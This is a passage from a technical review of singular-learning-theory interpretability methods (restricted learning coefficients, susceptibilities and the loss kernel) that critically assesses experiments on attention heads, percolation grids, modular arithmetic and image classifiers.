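The sampler also works at a finite scale. In a direction where the loss is hw²/2, the formula for λ̂ gives

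½ · nβh/(nβh + γ).

A direction contributes the full 1/2 only if its curvature h is much larger than γ/(nβ). For instance, if γ equals nβ, a direction of curvature 1 contributes 1/4. The sampler's settings therefore affect which directions count, much as the choice of ε does, so two researchers with different settings can obtain different values for the same network.

In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) choose the sampler's settings by running several independent chains starting from the trained weights and plotting the loss at each step. They accept settings for which the loss rises above its starting value and levels off, and reject them if the loss has large spikes or the chains level off at different values. These checks can detect an unstable sampler, but they do not establish that it has explored the whole region.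 Chains that start from the same point can agree because they have all missed the same part.

The estimates did well in deep linear networks but much worse in the small nonlinear networks of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues, where one pair of estimates was in the wrong order. This shows that even the order of the estimates can be unreliable, although the pair was computed with only one set of sampler settings. Researchers can remove one source of error by using the same settings throughout a study, and they can check their conclusions with a method that does not use the sampler. Some studies of parts of networks include such checks.

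### Coefficients for one component or one kind of data

A single λ for a whole network does not locate a change within it. Wang and colleagues introduced a way to restrict the coefficient to part of the network and part of the data. Let C be a component, such as one attention head, and let q′ be a data distribution, which need not be the one used in training. Hold all the weights outside C fixed, and let vol(t) be the volume of nearby settings of C that change the loss on q′ by less than t. The restricted coefficient is

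−lim log₂ [vol(t/2)/vol(t)] as t goes to zero.

It measures how many more bits one needs to specify the component's weights each time the tolerance halves.

Wang and colleagues estimated this coefficient throughout training for the 16 attention heads of the two-layer language model in which Hoogland and colleagues found developmental stages. Wang's team had separately classified the heads by function. Some attend to the previous token or the current one, and two are induction heads. They called the rest multigram heads, because removing them mainly harms the prediction of multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that may have gaps. When they grouped the heads by the shape of their coefficient curves, the groups matched these types. In the second layer, heads that memorised more multigrams had higher coefficients, and heads with a simple rule, such as matching brackets, had lower ones.

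The two induction heads had almost the same final coefficient on the full training data, but one had a much higher coefficient on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code. They then looked at the examples where removing each head did the most harm. The examples for this head contained more punctuation and special characters.

Wang and colleagues also found a circuit they had not known about. They estimated each head's coefficient on the predictions of a one-layer transformer, which can handle only simple multigrams. Partway through training, the coefficients of the first layer's multigram heads began to fall, and they suspected these heads had started to pass information to the second layer. To test this, they took a second-layer head that matches brackets and replaced the signals it receives from the multigram heads with average values.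 This raised the loss on nested brackets, starting at about the point in training where they expected the change, but had little effect on unnested brackets by the end of training.

The restricted coefficients suggested where to intervene, and this intervention provided the evidence that one head causally affects another. That is stronger evidence than a correlation between two curves. The match between curves and head types is less impressive, because "multigram head" is partly a category for the remaining heads, and the clustering needed the curves from the whole of training, not just their final values. Holding the other weights fixed also hides any compensation between heads, just as it hides compensation between a and b in y = abx.

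A low learning coefficient need not reflect any learned computation. As Bushnaq and colleagues point out, an attention head's output depends on two of its weight matrices only through their product, so both matrices can change without affecting the loss if their product stays the same. A weight can also change without affecting the loss if it has no effect on the network's output for any input in the data.

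### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define a susceptibility for networks, by analogy with a magnet's response to a small external field. In place of the field, they use a small change in the data. They mix a fraction h of another distribution q′ into the training distribution q, and ask how the posterior average of some function φ of the weights responds:

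χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0.

The posterior density contains the factor exp(−nβL), so differentiating it brings down −nβ times the change in the loss, and differentiating the normalising constant subtracts the average. The result is

χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L),

where L′ is the loss on q′ and the covariance is over weights sampled from the original posterior. No retraining is necessary. For a component C, Baker and colleagues take φ to be the increase in loss when only the weights of C vary. They can also compute χ for a single token y in a context x, by replacing L′ with the loss on that token.

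They interpret a negative susceptibility as a sign that the component helps to predict the token, and a positive one as a sign that the component suppresses the token, but a susceptibility can be positive without suppression. Suppose a component has one weight x and the average loss is x². A token whose loss is 2x² has a negative susceptibility, because its loss depends on the weight more than average. A token whose loss does not depend on x has a positive susceptibility, although the component does not suppress it. Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average over tokens before their analysis, so a positive value in their data can also mean below-average dependence.

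They computed these values for each attention head of the kind of language model that Wang and colleagues studied, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of heads that account for most of the variation. The main combination weighted the heads almost equally and separated the starts of words from their ends. It accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second.

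The second combination accounted for only 1.83% and 0.39% of the variance. But its weights were positive on exactly the heads that earlier work had assigned to the induction circuit, three in the first layer and two in the second, and negative on all the others. If the eight signs in a layer were random, except that they could not all be equal, the probability of such a match would be about 1 in 127 for each layer. Baker and colleagues found the same pattern in three further training runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

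The method therefore recovered a known group of cooperating heads from their responses to data. Earlier experiments that removed heads provided the group's name and the evidence that its heads work together. A token's susceptibility correlated very weakly with the change in its loss when a head was removed, so the two methods measure different things. Baker and colleagues consider sampling quality their main limitation.

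A susceptibility describes how a hypothetical Bayesian learner near the trained weights would respond to different data. Testing whether actual training responds the same way requires retraining. Hitchcock and colleagues did this with a 15-million-parameter transformer trained on percolation grids. Each example was a 16 × 16 grid in which every site was occupied with probability h, restricted to grids with a connected path of occupied sites from bottom to top. In training, h ranged from 0.35 to 0.6. The transformer predicted the sites one at a time, and Hitchcock and colleagues called a site critical if, given the earlier sites, no such path could exist unless that site was occupied.

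The susceptibility over all sites mainly reflected how well the network had adapted to each value of h. The part from critical sites was positive throughout and larger for small h. Hitchcock and colleagues took this to mean that the network learns percolation more effectively from sparse grids. They retrained the network with more sparse grids or more dense ones and had it complete half-finished grids. As predicted, it learned to produce connected paths sooner from sparse grids. Neither the loss on each type of grid nor the size of its gradient would have led to this prediction, although a product of two gradients gave a similar ordering.

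This is evidence that a susceptibility can predict the effect of an intervention on training, but there is also a simpler reason to expect the result. A network that predicted from the density alone would have a loss of −log 0.35 ≈ 1.05 at each critical site in the sparsest grids and −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51 in the densest, so learning about paths can reduce its loss more in sparse grids. The prediction concerns which data help a network learn a skill, not how the network carries it out.

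In a second experiment, Hitchcock and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the motion of 64 colliding particles and measured how its attention heads responded to data with stronger collisions. The susceptibility was positive early in training and became negative as the error on colliding particles fell rapidly. When measured on all the weights, it stayed flat. This connects the improvement to the attention heads, but the architecture already made that connection likely, because one particle's state can affect the prediction for another only through the heads. Hitchcock and colleagues did not systematically test how their results depend on the sampler's settings.

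### The loss kernel

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, compare inputs instead of components. For inputs z and z′, they define

K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)],

where ℓ is the loss on one input and the covariance is over weights sampled near the trained ones. (This K is not the excess loss.) A high value means that the same changes to the weights affect both inputs.

Two networks can have different kernels even when their excess losses have the same germ. Suppose one weight in the first network handles inputs 1 and 2 and the other handles inputs 3 and 4, while in the second network the pairs are 1 and 3, and 2 and 4. If the loss is quadratic in each weight, both excess losses have the same germ, with λ = 1. The kernels differ because each one shows which inputs share a weight. This extra information comes from keeping the loss on each input separate, so the kernel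 is not a property of the singularity of the average loss.

Adam and colleagues prove that if two tasks use separate sets of weights, the covariance between their losses is zero, because the sampling distribution factors into one part for each set and the losses are therefore independent. They tested this with a two-layer transformer that learned addition and division modulo 97. The kernel separated the two tasks, and the covariances between losses on different tasks were close to zero. A small third group contained the problems that divide zero by another number, where the answer is always zero.

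This agrees with the theorem, but Adam and colleagues did not establish that the network used separate weights for the two tasks. They also gave each task its own tokens, so the weights that represent those tokens were separate from the start. This could account for some of the difference.

The localisation term can also create a correlation between independent parts. The earlier model, which outputs x on one input and x + y on another, separates into two modules after a change of coordinates. Without localisation, its losses on the two inputs are uncorrelated. Localisation correlates them because it acts on the original weights. The correlation is 1/6 when γ = nβ and approaches 1/2 as γ grows. In the arithmetic experiment γ was 60 times nβ, although the size of the effect also depends on the curvature of the loss. Adam and colleagues recognise that separate mechanisms may not use separate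 weights, and suggest that a version of the kernel for the population loss might not depend on coordinates.

They also applied the kernel to Inception-v1, an image classifier, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Images with highly correlated losses often looked alike or belonged to related categories, and the pattern resembled WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts that people had compiled independently. At low values of γ, the nearest neighbours mostly shared a colour, while at high values they shared a category.

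Some of this structure can appear without any learning. Adam and colleagues could recover the label of every image from an untrained network after ten sampling steps, because random changes to the final layer affect all images with the same label together. They therefore removed direct links between images with the same label before mapping the data. They describe the kernel as a source of hypotheses and say it reveals correlation, not causation.

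In their most controlled test on images, they gave 1,000 training images wrong labels and trained the network until it converged, so that it had to memorise exceptions. The loss on these images varied about twice as much during sampling as the loss on the others, and a mislabelled image had a higher variance than a normal one about 96% of the time. The network's performance on memorised images was thus more sensitive to small changes in its weights, as expected if memorising an exception requires more precise weights than applying a shared rule. The test does not identify which weights store the exceptions or how the network retrieves them.
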